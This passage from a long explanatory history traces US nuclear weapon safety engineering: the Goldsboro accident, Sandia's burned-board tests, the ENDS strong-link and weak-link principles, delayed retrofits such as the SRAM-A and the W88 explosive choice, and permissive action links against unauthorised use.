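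In October 1969, Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a memo subtitled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". Of the first bomb's four safety mechanisms, one was not effective in the air, and the bomber's break-up had defeated two more. That left only the arm/safe switch, which he called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013) quotes his conclusion that the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert. Jones thought a B-52 breaking up in the air was likely to release its bombs in a "near normal fashion", and that the safety mechanisms were "not complex enough" to handle such a release.

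One-point safety would not have helped at Goldsboro, because it concerns explosions that start at a single place. The danger there was that the bomb's own firing system would set off all the detonators together, as it was supposed to do in war. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) therefore calls one-point safety "entirely irrelevant" to this accident.

The last switch worked in this accident, but Jones pointed out that weapons had flown on other occasions with this switch closed, because of shorted wires or human error. Stevens describes a similar fault in 1962, when crews at an overseas base unloaded four Mark 28 bombs and found their switches in the armed position. After a seven-month investigation, Paul Souder of Sandia traced the cause to a loose nut in a junction box on the aircraft. The nut had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing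 the crew's control box. The Department of Defense did not classify the event as an accident. In an internal film quoted by the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, a Sandia safety engineer says "we're fortunate" that the Goldsboro bombs did not have the same fault.

### What the burned boards showed

In 1968, as the Pentagon issued its numerical limits for accidents, Sandia set up a group to study how weapons behaved in fires and crashes. Donnell explains that designers had until then relied on assumptions nobody had properly tested. They expected that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would make the weapon a dud.

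The group burned and crushed real parts, and the results shocked its engineers. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. An impact or a stray electrical signal could force a switch closed. Some short circuits caused further faults and made the weapon more dangerous instead of disabling it. Heat could also start the high-voltage thermal battery, as Burr notes, so a fire might supply both the power for an explosion and a path for the current.

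These findings weakened almost every earlier safety argument, because engineers had analysed weapons from their circuit diagrams. A switch blocks current only if the current has to pass through it, and once a circuit board has melted, current may flow round the switch. Donnell concludes that a part may fail to provide protection in an accident unless it was designed specifically to survive one. He adds that designers should assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity will all occur in a single accident, possibly in the worst order.

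Sandia displayed the damaged parts in what became known as the "burned board room", where managers and visiting defence officials could inspect them. Within two years, the safety engineers had worked out a new approach. Some of it was already in Sandia's 1961 report, which had recommended isolating the detonators from sources of energy and studying parts that disable themselves in an accident. The new idea was to stop trying to predict the behaviour of every wire and board. Engineers would instead rely on a few special parts whose behaviour they could predict, and arrange the weapon so that its safety did not depend on the rest.

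### The principles of ENDS

The result was Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), which Sandia's engineers describe in terms of isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence.

Isolation means keeping energy away from the parts that a nuclear detonation requires, such as the firing set and the detonators. A strong metal barrier surrounds these parts and also acts as a Faraday cage, a conducting shell that shields its contents from outside electricity. Engineers call the space inside the barrier the exclusion region. Donnell notes that some energy always leaks through the barrier. Designers therefore have to work out how much leakage, and what kind, the parts inside can tolerate.

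The weapon must still work when someone with authority orders its use, so the barrier needs a path for the arming signals. Incompatibility means that the signal that opens this path must be unlike anything an accident could produce. Wolfgang says designers should avoid 440-volt, three-phase electricity, for example, because it is a common commercial supply. The 28 volts that drove the older ready/safe switches had the same weakness.

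In an ENDS weapon, a mechanical switch called a strong link keeps electricity from reaching the parts that set off the detonators. It opens only when it receives the unique signal, a complex pattern designed to be very unlikely to occur by chance. The weapon does not contain the pattern until someone deliberately arms it, so an internal fault cannot release a stored copy. A wrong pattern locks the strong link permanently in the safe position.

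The lock is important because an accident can produce many electrical pulses. In an invented example, the correct signal is a pattern of 20 pulses, each one of two types. There are 2²⁰ possible patterns, or about a million, so a random pattern has about a 1 in a million chance of being correct. If a damaged cable produced a thousand different random patterns, the chance that one of them was correct would rise to about 1 in 1,000. A switch that locks after the first mistake allows only one attempt, which keeps the chance at about 1 in a million. Real accidents don't produce purely random pulses, so engineers also have to choose a pattern unlike the steady or repetitive signals that damaged equipment tends to generate.

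Donnell describes the unique signal as an "unambiguous indication of human intent". It shows that someone chose to arm the weapon, whereas the sensors on the older bombs could detect only a fall. The signal cannot show that the person had permission. Sandia used coded locks for that and deliberately kept them separate from the safety devices.

The third principle, inoperability, deals with accidents so severe that the barrier or the strong links will eventually fail. Designers include a weak link, an essential part that fails before they do and leaves the weapon permanently unable to produce a nuclear explosion. It may contain a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barrier gives way. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to break and release the water long before the steel around it softens.

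Engineers can multiply the failure probabilities of separate protections only if the protections fail independently. Donnell writes that a weapon needs at least three safety subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions.

Designers following these principles aim for "assured safety", which means that a weapon's critical parts stay isolated from dangerous energy until the weapon can no longer work. Meeting this definition depends only on whether the weapon stops working before the isolation fails.

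### A fire from ignition to permanent failure

Wolfgang illustrates the order in which components fail with an imaginary transport accident involving a downed power line and burning fuel. The warhead in his example has an ordinary internal safety switch, two strong links and a weak link.

Before the accident, the strong links are in the safe position and the weapon contains no unique signal. The crash damages the ordinary switch, which is then assumed to provide no protection. When the live power line touches the weapon, most of the current stays outside the metal barrier. Any that reaches the arming wires stops at the strong links, because mains electricity does not have the right pattern. The weak link is still intact, so safety depends on the two strong links.

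Then the fuel catches fire. The heat first reaches the wiring outside the exclusion region. Insulation may fail, wires may touch and circuit boards may melt, much as they did in Sandia's tests. The weapon remains safe because the designers did not rely on any of those parts. As the heat moves inwards, the strong links warm up too. They still block stray energy, but engineers are less sure how they will behave at higher temperatures.

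The heat disables the weak link before the strong links get hot enough to risk failing. The weapon is then permanently inoperable, even if firefighters put out the fire and the parts cool. If the strong links later soften and the barrier opens, electricity from the power line could reach the firing parts, but they cannot set off a nuclear explosion without the weak link.

In every design, the weak link has to fail before the strong link does in a fire. Engineers call this the "thermal race". Wolfgang compares the strong link to a steel padlock and the weak link to an ice cream bar. Even with such a wide difference, designers have to consider how heat travels through the weapon, because a fire on one side could heat a strong link while the weak link stayed cool.

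A thermal weak link does not help in an accident without heat. If the power line fell on the weapon but nothing caught fire, only the strong links would separate the current from the firing parts. Some designs therefore add weak links that fail when something hits or crushes the weapon.

ENDS also does not stop the high explosive from burning or detonating. In the fire just described, the explosive could still go off and scatter plutonium, as it did after the crashes at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland. Making such an explosion less likely requires a different explosive.

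### How far ENDS eased the dilemma

With the older switches, designers had to trade one demand against the other, because accidents and authorised use produced similar voltages and movements. If they made a switch require a higher voltage or a stronger acceleration before it closed, fewer accidents would close it, but it would also be more likely to stay open in wartime if the power was low or the launch was unusually gentle.

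The unique signal removes most of that overlap, because an accident is very unlikely to produce it. A strong link can therefore be extremely hard to open by accident and still open readily for the crew. Weak links also ease the conflict between safety and readiness, because they disable the weapon only in accidents, when it doesn't need to work.

ENDS still reduces reliability. A weapon cannot work without its weak link, so a manufacturing defect in that part would create a dud. The strong links must operate too, and one that locks after a wrong signal would also lock if faulty equipment garbled a genuine signal. Each of these risks may be tiny, and Wolfgang gives no figure for them, but ENDS adds new ways for an authorised order to fail.

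Checking the parts is also demanding. To prove that a finished strong link would survive a fire, engineers would have to burn it, which would make it unusable in a weapon. Donnell writes that nobody can "test-in" safety, because full accident tests are too expensive and the facilities for some of them do not exist. Engineers instead give each safety-critical feature a special mark, control any change to its design, and verify the materials and manufacturing processes. They also destroy samples from the stockpile over the weapon's life. Because each critical feature adds to this work, designers try to use as few as possible.

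Accidents have provided little evidence about how well ENDS works. The most recent one Weaver lists happened in Arkansas in September 1980, only three years after the first ENDS weapons entered service. A repairman dropped a socket in a missile silo, and the missile later exploded. In 2008, a maintenance crew found that a fire had burned unnoticed in a Minuteman silo five days earlier. The fire destroyed cables leading to the missile but did not damage the warhead, so it did not test the weak links. It shows why designers want protection that works when nobody is there to respond.

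ENDS also did not reverse the military's choice of sealed-pit weapons in the 1950s. A weapon kept without its nuclear material was safer than any sealed-pit weapon can be, but the military had decided that it was too slow. Richard Brodie, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the safety programme in 1987, wrote that an assembled weapon always has a "nonzero probability" of detonating by accident. He argued that the country could not claim to be doing everything possible for safety as long as the Pentagon kept assembled weapons on alert. Sandia's 1961 report had suggested that safer weapons might make a higher state of readiness acceptable. Better safety can therefore lead to a higher alert level instead of a lower overall risk.

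The aircraft also had to be able to send the unique signal, and some could not. Stevens gives the example of the B61-5, an early ENDS bomb that the Air Force kept on alert aboard ageing F-4 fighter-bombers in Europe. The F-4 lacked the equipment to send the signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground, as late as possible, when they entered the code for the permissive action link. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's case during loading, so the bombs stood on alert with one of their two protections against accidental nuclear detonation already disabled.

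## Why known safety improvements were delayed

Sandia's engineers developed ENDS in 1972, and the first bombs with it entered the stockpile in 1977. Weapons with insensitive high explosive (IHE), which is very unlikely to detonate in a fire or crash, followed in 1979. But at the start of 1990, only 52% of American nuclear weapons had ENDS and 25% had IHE, according to the expert panel that Sidney Drell chaired for the House Armed Services Committee. The weapons without ENDS did not meet the limits on accidental detonation that Walske set in 1968.

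Sandia could report a hazard and propose a remedy, but changing a warhead required the military's approval and money from Congress. Weaver writes that even in the 1970s and 1980s, getting both routinely took years or decades for improvements that design engineers considered urgent. In his view, officials were overconfident because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, and they feared that each added safety part might cause duds.

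### How the rules ranked safety

A 1984 Pentagon directive covered conflicts between safety and military performance. It required the services to design, maintain, transport, store and use nuclear weapons with "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements".

This may sound like an instruction to balance two goals, but it puts one ahead of the other. A designer following it has to solve this problem:

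*choose the safest design among those whose performance meets the requirement*

The rule excludes a design that falls slightly short on range, however much safer it is. If officials had weighed range against safety, they could have given up a little range for a large gain in safety. Because the services wrote the requirements, they also effectively decided how safe a weapon could be. A demanding requirement could exclude a safety feature without anyone having to argue that the feature was not worth including.

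Department of Energy policy in the 1980s made public health and safety "of paramount concern" in its part of the nuclear weapons programme. In 1978, the Senate Armed Services Committee had strongly recommended insensitive high explosive (IHE) for all future nuclear weapons. The Departments of Defense and Energy agreed in 1983 to use IHE in new weapons, except where design and operational requirements called for conventional explosive, which is smaller and lighter for the same energy.

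The Pentagon has since revised its wording several times. *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) added cost as a limit, calling for safety improvements to be "consistent with cost and operational feasibility". *DoDD 3150.02* (2013) called for "maximum nuclear weapons surety, consistent with operational requirements". The December 2024 instruction that replaced it removed the word "maximum" from that sentence but kept the condition about operational requirements. The practical effect may be small, because the department still wants approved safety technology in weapons "to the maximum extent practical".

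The Pentagon also had a programme for improving weapons already in service, but its budget was limited and officials gave priority to building new ones. The Drell panel found that many older weapons stayed in the stockpile unmodified because officials expected replacements. If a replacement always seems to be a few years away, modifying the existing weapon never seems worthwhile, even if the wait lasts decades.

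Each service also ran its own safety reviews. A study group examined every weapon system and proposed rules for handling it, and members who disagreed could file a minority opinion. Stevens counted about 50 of these between 1960 and 1975. Over 90% came from the only civilian with a vote, who represented the Atomic Energy Commission or its successor. Sandia's engineers attended as advisers and could not vote.

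A lone dissenter sometimes forced a change. In a 1970 review of the Polaris A3, a submarine missile, the Commission's representative, Richard Shay, argued that a knowledgeable crew member could get through the metal shields protecting the launch circuits. Two military members agreed at first but withdrew their support when the Navy offered some immediate fixes. Shay then showed how easily someone could get through the shields and took the case to Walske. The Navy eventually had to make changes that cost millions of dollars.

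### The warning of 1974

When a weapon was new, Sandia could act quickly. Its tests showed that high current could char a circuit board in the W72, a warhead for the Walleye guided bomb, and create unintended paths for electricity. Only about five of the warheads existed at the time, and Sandia's managers immediately urged a halt to production and a recall. Engineers then added fuses to the design.

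Bombs already in service were much harder to change. Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year, he had reviewed the stockpile in light of the burned-board tests and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a serious safety risk. He proposed fitting ENDS to four types of older bomb, and his superior, Glenn Fowler, agreed.

Sandia's own managers were the first to reject the plan. Stevens recounts that at a meeting on 1 February 1974, two vice presidents argued that a retrofit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. Their view prevailed. In April, Fowler and Peurifoy brought the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran military applications for the Atomic Energy Commission, but he did not take it up.

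On 15 November 1974, Fowler put the warning in a formal letter to Graves. He recommended a ten-year programme to retire seven types of air-delivered weapon or fit them with ENDS, and to replace four other types with new weapons. Until then, he wanted officials to tell the secretary of defense about the risks of quick reaction alert, in which armed aircraft stood ready to take off at short notice. He also wanted such alerts limited to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

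Some people in the Pentagon called it the "Halloween letter" because it had so shocked Donald Cotter, the official who insisted the stockpile was safe. Cotter and Graves visited Sandia to see the burned parts and, by Stevens's second-hand account, were very angry. Burr also quotes Stevens as saying that people were indignant that the laboratories would "blow the whistles on themselves".

Stevens describes most of the Pentagon's response as delay disguised as requests for detailed safety studies. This is one side's view, since he was one of Sandia's leading advocates for the retrofits. Asking for a study before modifying so many types of weapon was not unreasonable, and Stevens praises the quality of the joint study that followed in 1975 and 1976. But the departments did not begin modifying weapons until 1984, so the study explains only a small part of the delay.

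Lack of information does not explain the delay. By mid-1985, Sandia had given its burned-board briefing about 245 times, to audiences that included secretaries of military departments and senior officers. That year, a presidential task group under William Clark said engineers had identified the technical remedies in 1973, and called it "distressing" that modifications had not begun until 1984.

The warning had more effect on weapons still being designed. Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, soon had IHE made mandatory for the B77, the only new nuclear weapon then in development. ENDS entered service in new bombs seven years before anyone began fitting it to old ones. A designer can allow for the weight and wiring of a safety feature from the start, whereas retrofitting requires recalling weapons that commanders rely on.

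### The SRAM-A on alert bombers

Of the weapons without ENDS, the SRAM-A worried the Drell panel most. It was a short-range nuclear missile with a W69 warhead, carried by Strategic Air Command's bombers. Crews on ground alert practised starting the bombers' engines quickly with the missiles aboard.

Keeping the force ready also exposed its weapons to fire and impact. An engine could catch fire during one of these drills, and because the bombers stood near runways, another aircraft could crash into them while taking off or landing. According to *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), the published extract from their panel's report, either accident could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation.

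Specialists had repeatedly raised concerns about the missile since 1974. In 1988 a review group under Gordon Moe warned the Department of Energy that "attention to safety has waned". It believed the potential for a nuclear weapon accident would remain unacceptably high until officials dealt with the outstanding problems. Many of the missiles were still on alert or in the active stockpile in early 1990.

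The concern then became public, and on 8 June 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced that the SRAM-A would come off the alert bombers while the Air Force studied its safety. Sixteen years of internal warnings had not led to the missile's removal. The easing of the Cold War probably also contributed to the decision, because taking the missiles off alert was a much smaller military sacrifice in 1990 than it would have been in 1974.

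Storing the missiles made them safer in peacetime but did not correct their design. The panel did not think Cheney's decision went far enough, because the missiles remained in the war reserve. In a severe crisis, the Air Force might load them onto bombers again, when crews would be under great stress.

The same panel praised the departments for quickly modifying some nuclear artillery shells after discovering a serious safety problem. The decision process could therefore work fast, even for weapons in service.

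The Titan II shows the danger of keeping an ageing missile. The Air Force deployed the liquid-fuelled Titan II in 1963 and kept it until 1987, although the solid-fuelled Minuteman was available throughout those years. In September 1980, near Damascus, Arkansas, a repairman dropped a socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced and hit the missile, which began to leak fuel. Weaver writes that the vapours exploded eight and a half hours later, killing one person and seriously injuring others. The warhead was intact and there was no radioactive contamination. A safer warhead would not have prevented the explosion, because it came from the missile's fuel.

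### The choice of explosive for the W88

The W88 is a warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched Trident II missile. When its designers had to choose an explosive in 1983, IHE had already been in service for four years. Safety experts wanted IHE, but the Navy overruled them, according to Burr.

IHE has about two-thirds of the energy of conventional explosive per pound, so a warhead needs roughly one and a half times the weight of explosive to get the same energy. The Navy wanted the Trident II to reach its maximum range with a full load of eight W88s. Drell and colleagues list three ways in which it could have made room for IHE:

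| Change | What the Navy would have kept | What it would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Less powerful warheads | Full range and eight warheads | A modest amount of each warhead's yield |
| A shorter range | Eight warheads at full yield | Perhaps 10% of the missile's range |
| Fewer warheads | Full range and yield | One of the eight warheads |

Under the last option, a submarine with 24 missiles would have carried 168 warheads instead of 192. The 10% loss of range would have reduced the area of ocean from which a submarine could hit a given target by about 19%, because that area grows roughly with the square of the missile's range. A smaller patrol area makes submarines easier to find, which weakens the force's ability to survive and retaliate.

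These drawbacks mattered to the "always" side, but none would have made the missile useless. But under the Pentagon's rule, the Navy did not have to show that the extra range was worth the added danger. It had a requirement for full range with a full load, which the missile could not meet with insensitive high explosive (IHE).

The missile's propellant created a further hazard. To fit a three-stage missile into a submarine, designers arranged the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor instead of placing them on top. They filled that motor with a high-energy propellant that can detonate. A safer composite propellant was available, which catches fire about as easily but is extremely hard to detonate.

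| Property | Conventional explosive | IHE | High-energy propellant | Composite propellant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest charge that can start a detonation | about 0.001 ounces | over 4 ounces | about 0.001 ounces | over 350 ounces |
| Diameter below which a detonation dies out | about 0.1 inches | 0.5 inches | about 0.1 inches | over 40 inches |
| Shock pressure that causes detonation | 20 kilobars | 90 kilobars | 30 kilobars | no threshold established |
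| Impact speed that causes detonation | 100 mph | 1,200 to 1,300 mph | – | – |

The high-energy propellant gives about 4% more thrust for the same rate of fuel use. Changing only the third stage to composite propellant would have shortened the missile's range by less than 4% (100 to 150 nautical miles).

The panel worried about an accident while a crew was loading a missile into a submarine. An impact could detonate the third-stage motor and drive fragments into the sides of the warheads around it, detonating their conventional explosive and scattering plutonium. A nuclear yield was also possible, because the fragments might set off the explosive at several points at once. A warhead could therefore meet the one-point safety rule and still be unsafe in this accident.

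The risk in a loading accident depends on two probabilities:

*chance that a warhead explodes = chance that the motor detonates × chance that the fragments then set off the warhead*

Composite propellant would reduce the first probability, and IHE would reduce the second. Either change could therefore make the accident much less likely, and using both would protect against a mistake in either estimate. The panel wanted the government to work out these probabilities before deciding, and complained that the data needed for a credible analysis were still missing seven years after the design choice.

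The Navy argued that IHE would add almost nothing to the safety of its missiles, because they spent their time at sea or at a few guarded bases and were not flown over towns. Accident records gave this view some support, since about 84% of serious American nuclear weapon accidents had involved aircraft. But an isolated base does more to limit the number of people an accident harms than to limit the chance of an accident. The panel estimated that detonating the conventional explosive in a single warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind, an area that could extend well outside a base. Handling accidents also continued. The Washington Times (2004) reported that a Trident missile from the submarine *Georgia* was damaged at the Bangor base, near Puget Sound.

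### Conflicts of interest and the panel's remedies

The Drell panel traced much of the delay to the people who judged safety. Two groups examined each weapon, one to coordinate its development and one to review its safety, and the service that would use the weapon always chaired both. Most members were officers of that service or civilians who reported to it, so an officer who pressed a safety objection could obstruct a weapon that his own superiors wanted.

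The same problem existed higher up. In response to Clark's task group, Congress had created the Nuclear Weapons Council to oversee the stockpile, but two of its three members came from the Department of Defense. The chairman of the Council's new safety committee came from the Department of Energy, but by law he had to be a serving general or admiral. In 1990 he was a one-star rear admiral and some of the officers on his committee had two stars, so the panel thought that disagreeing with them could threaten his career.

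The Department of Energy was also poorly placed to argue for safety. For more than three years before October 1990, its post of assistant secretary for defence programmes was either vacant or held by an acting official. At the Pentagon, the official in charge of nuclear weapon matters reported to the secretary through three layers of management and had also become responsible for chemical and biological weapons.

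To counter these pressures, the panel proposed that every weapon in the stockpile or under development have a "red team" to look for flaws. Nobody on the red team could belong to the team developing the weapon. Sandia would look for technical defects in the whole weapon system. Los Alamos and Livermore would chair reviews of each other's nuclear designs, and the Defense Nuclear Agency would examine how the services handled weapons in the field.

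If a red team could not settle a disagreement with the designers, it could go directly to the Nuclear Weapons Council and, if necessary, to the secretaries of defense and energy, so officials could no longer bury a warning by sending it to another committee. The panel also wanted an independent advisory committee reporting to both secretaries, and a Department of Energy representative to chair the Council whenever it discussed safety.

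The panel recommended ENDS for the entire stockpile. It also recommended IHE and fire-resistant pits for all bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft. A fire-resistant pit is designed to contain molten plutonium for several hours in a fuel fire at about 1,000°C. It could fail if exposed to burning rocket propellant, which is much hotter, or if the surrounding explosive detonated, so it is mainly useful in weapons that also have IHE.

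Some of the institutional conflict remains. Under a later Department of Energy order, officials can refer unresolved safety issues to the Nuclear Weapons Council. But the secretary of each military department still sets up and convenes the group that reviews the safety of that department's weapons.

### Whether a safer W88 was worth the cost

The panel asked the government to consider redesigning the Trident II and the W88, especially because production of the warhead had stopped. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made its pits, had shut down. The panel also expected arms control to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. With fewer warheads, a missile using IHE and composite propellant could fly farther than the existing version, so the original reason for rejecting IHE was becoming weaker.

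The government decided against a redesign. *No Design Changes Are Warranted*, Greg Mello's 1995 analysis for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs, collects the officials' explanations. In 1992 Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior nuclear official, told the Senate that a review of all nuclear-armed ballistic missiles had found too little evidence to justify changing their warheads or propellants. In 1993 John Deutch of the Pentagon said that using insensitive high explosive (IHE) in the W88 would not be worth its cost of more than $3 billion. Rear Admiral John Mitchell, who ran the Navy's missile programme, saw "no gain in safety in changing to insensitive high explosive".

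Two outside specialists, Harvey and Michalowski (1994), found in *Nuclear weapons safety: The case of Trident* that safer missiles and warheads would have only a minor effect on military operations, especially with fewer warheads per missile. They expected the changes to cost several billion dollars and require a small number of nuclear tests. *Nuclear Weapons Safety and Trident*, a Stanford University study, concluded that nobody could reliably calculate the probability of a serious accident. The safety gain that Mitchell dismissed was therefore hard to measure.

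The Navy did adopt a cheaper precaution. Instead of loading missiles with the warheads attached, crews began attaching the warheads after the missile was in its launch tube. By Mello's account, Drell said there was then "no worry" about a warhead exploding at the dockside. The new procedure protected against the loading accident without changing the explosive or propellant and without reducing range or yield. But it relied on crews following it, whereas IHE would protect the warhead in any accident.

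Mello, a critic of the weapons laboratories, opposed a redesign for other reasons. He calculated that weapon safety upgrades provided several orders of magnitude less safety per dollar than other federal safety spending. Nobody was known to have died from plutonium released in a weapon accident, while making new warheads would expose workers to radiation and create waste. He suspected that the laboratories were promoting safety to protect their budgets after the Cold War.

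A rough calculation supports part of his case. The Drell panel estimated that cleaning up after the explosive in one warhead detonated would cost half a billion dollars or more. If cleanup were the only consequence, a $3 billion change would have to prevent about six such accidents to pay for itself. But an accident on a submarine could involve several warheads, and the estimate excludes deaths, political damage and the small chance of a nuclear yield. Those are the main reasons for worrying about the W88, so cleanup costs alone can't show whether the change was worth making.

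Mello's case also depended on changes since 1990. President George H. W. Bush had taken the strategic bombers off alert in September 1991, and the services were retiring many older weapons. By 1995 the remaining arsenal was much safer than the one Fowler had written about. The argument that further upgrades brought little benefit would have been far weaker in 1974, when aircraft on alert carried weapons without ENDS.

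The end of nuclear testing also made it harder to add the insensitive high explosive (IHE) that the Navy had put off in 1983. The United States stopped testing in the early 1990s, and engineers thought they would need several tests to prove a warhead with a different explosive. Drell and Peurifoy, both longstanding advocates of safer weapons, came to oppose changing a certified nuclear design without testing the result. They thought a durable worldwide effort against the spread of nuclear weapons would do more for safety than further improvements to part of the American arsenal. If officials still wanted a safer Trident II, they suggested shielding the third-stage motor, changing its propellant or removing that stage.

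Weaver, writing in 2014, considered warhead safety a mature field whose methods could be useful to people working on security and related problems, though he did not mean that every warhead had every available protection. Engineers had largely solved the problem of preventing an accidental nuclear detonation, which was the purpose of ENDS, but the chance of scattering plutonium still depended on which explosive a warhead used.

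### Later warheads

The W88 still uses conventional explosive. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, has updated the warhead in a programme that NNSA's *W88 Alteration 370* describes as a response to ageing. The programme replaces the arming, fuzing and firing equipment and renews the conventional explosive without switching to insensitive high explosive (IHE).

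The Air Force has made a different choice for its next land-based missile. In August 2018, the Nuclear Weapons Council approved military requirements that made IHE compulsory in a new warhead, the W87-1. It will replace the W78, a Minuteman III warhead with conventional explosive. NNSA's *W78 Replacement Program (W87-1)* (2018) explains that IHE would be difficult to fit inside the W78's re-entry shell, but that the planned missile has room for a larger shell.

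In this case, the wording that once allowed the Navy to reject IHE now rules out weapons without it, because the operational requirements include IHE. The services also gained from IHE, which NNSA expected to simplify security and to let workers at its Pantex plant in Texas handle several weapons in one room instead of isolating each in a special cell. NNSA thought this might double the rate of work.

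NNSA also expected to save little by keeping conventional explosive. It estimated that the W87-1 would cost $8.6 billion to $14.8 billion, compared with $8.5 billion to $14.3 billion for refurbishing the W78. Both ranges are wide, and they exclude the cost of making new pits for the W87-1. NNSA had also already decided against refurbishment when it made the estimates. Congress's auditor, the GAO, noted that the W87-1 could become the most expensive warhead modernisation to date.

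The new design also avoids the testing problem that discouraged changes to the W88. Engineers are basing the warhead on a nuclear component that the United States tested before it ended underground nuclear testing, according to NNSA's *W87-1 Modification Program* (2019).

Mello wrote in 1995 that the W78 was already being retired, which was one reason he saw little need to worry about warheads without IHE. The W78 was still on Minuteman missiles in 2018. NNSA's plan that year was to have the W87-1 ready for the new missile by 2030.

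## Locks against unauthorised use

The safety features of a modern warhead protect it against fires, crashes and stray electricity, but they do much less to stop someone who has an intact weapon and the equipment to arm it from using it without orders. A strong link opens for anyone who sends the right signal, with or without permission. Before the 1960s, the United States relied mainly on guards and procedures to prevent such misuse, and these were weak in Europe.

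### American bombs on allied aircraft

The Atomic Energy Act required American nuclear weapons to stay in American possession, even those that allied forces would deliver in a war. But by 1960, NATO kept some allied aircraft on quick reaction alert with American bombs aboard. Late that year, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, inspected bases in Europe. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory, went with them.

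Agnew saw German fighter-bombers carrying nuclear weapons at one airbase, with a young American soldier guarding them. Burr recounts that in Sandia's documentary, Agnew recalled asking the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs and not worry about it. A bullet can set off a weapon's high explosive, so Agnew was in effect accepting a risk of scattering plutonium to stop a nuclear weapon from leaving without permission.

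Chet Holifield, who chaired the committee, said at a hearing in September 1962 that the Americans had "just a token custody" of the weapons at these bases. In the transcript, which the National Security Archive has published, he says he fears espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments. Agnew had suggested an electronic lock with a master control in American hands, which would protect the weapons even in what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt".

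The worry extended beyond allies to units in the field. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), an OpEdNews repost of a National Security Archive briefing, quotes an official named Pender on a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its tone made him feel that these units would use their weapons as they saw fit in a conflict, without waiting for the president.

In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, listed four purposes that a lock might serve. His memo accompanies the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Each purpose is technically harder to achieve than the one before:

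- stopping a single "psychotic" individual from using a weapon
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in battle
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it

Wiesner thought existing measures already partly met the first purpose. Fully meeting the last would require weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock, which engineers had not yet developed.

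He set out five possible programmes. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. It would cost $2.9 million and take until June 1963. The widest covered all the nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO in Europe, including those of American units and of carrier aircraft in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the widest programme on 6 June 1962.

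By the time of the Cuban missile crisis that October, some weapons had locks, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. The American commander there was under orders from Kennedy to destroy or disable the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission, a remedy much like Agnew's. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that many shorter-range weapons still had no lock, and fitting them took about two more years.

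### From a valid order to an enabled weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a weapon or attached to it. The locks were first called "prescribed action links", but officials later changed the name to one that sounded less restrictive to officers.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes how an American weapon is released to an allied unit. The order travels by two routes. NATO commanders authorise the allied unit to carry out the mission, and American commanders authorise the US soldiers guarding the weapon to hand it over and release it. The guards transfer the weapon only when a valid order has arrived by both routes.

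A code from higher headquarters unlocks the PAL, which then lets the weapon's prearming circuits work. The weapon is now enabled but not armed. It still needs the signals that open its strong links, and its sensors must still detect the motions of a real delivery. The PAL therefore adds a check on authorisation to the existing checks on intent and flight.

Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If the president's staff kept it, control would be tight, but using the weapon would depend on a long chain of communications. If the American officer beside the weapon kept it, the weapon would be as ready as it had been without a lock. The lock can therefore favour either control or readiness, depending on who has the code.

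A lock also has to withstand guessing. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, and a thief who can try as many as he likes will eventually find the right one. If the lock allows only five attempts, his chance is 1 in 200,000. Some PALs limit attempts in this way, and after too many wrong codes the weapon has to go back to the factory.

Limiting attempts will rarely stop a crew that has the right code. If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of a typing mistake, independent of the others, five failures in a row have a 1 in 10 billion chance. But if headquarters has sent the wrong code, every attempt will fail. The main danger to an authorised order therefore comes from how people issue, change and distribute the codes.

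Some weapons have further protections, which the Department of Defense describes in general terms. Command disablement lets a crew make essential parts unusable without an explosion, for example if enemy troops are about to overrun its position. An active protection system detects an attempt to reach critical parts and automatically damages or destroys them. This is close to what Wiesner wanted for a stolen weapon, but a false alarm would make a working weapon unusable.

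### Why officials speak of delay

The Department of Defense's 1996 manual says that PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) similarly refers to "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation.

This caution is reasonable because someone who has stolen a weapon can work on it out of sight, with whatever tools and knowledge he can obtain. Designers can make his task extremely hard, but they cannot test a lock against every person who might ever attack it. They can more realistically aim to meet this condition:

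*time the lock holds > time needed to get the weapon back*

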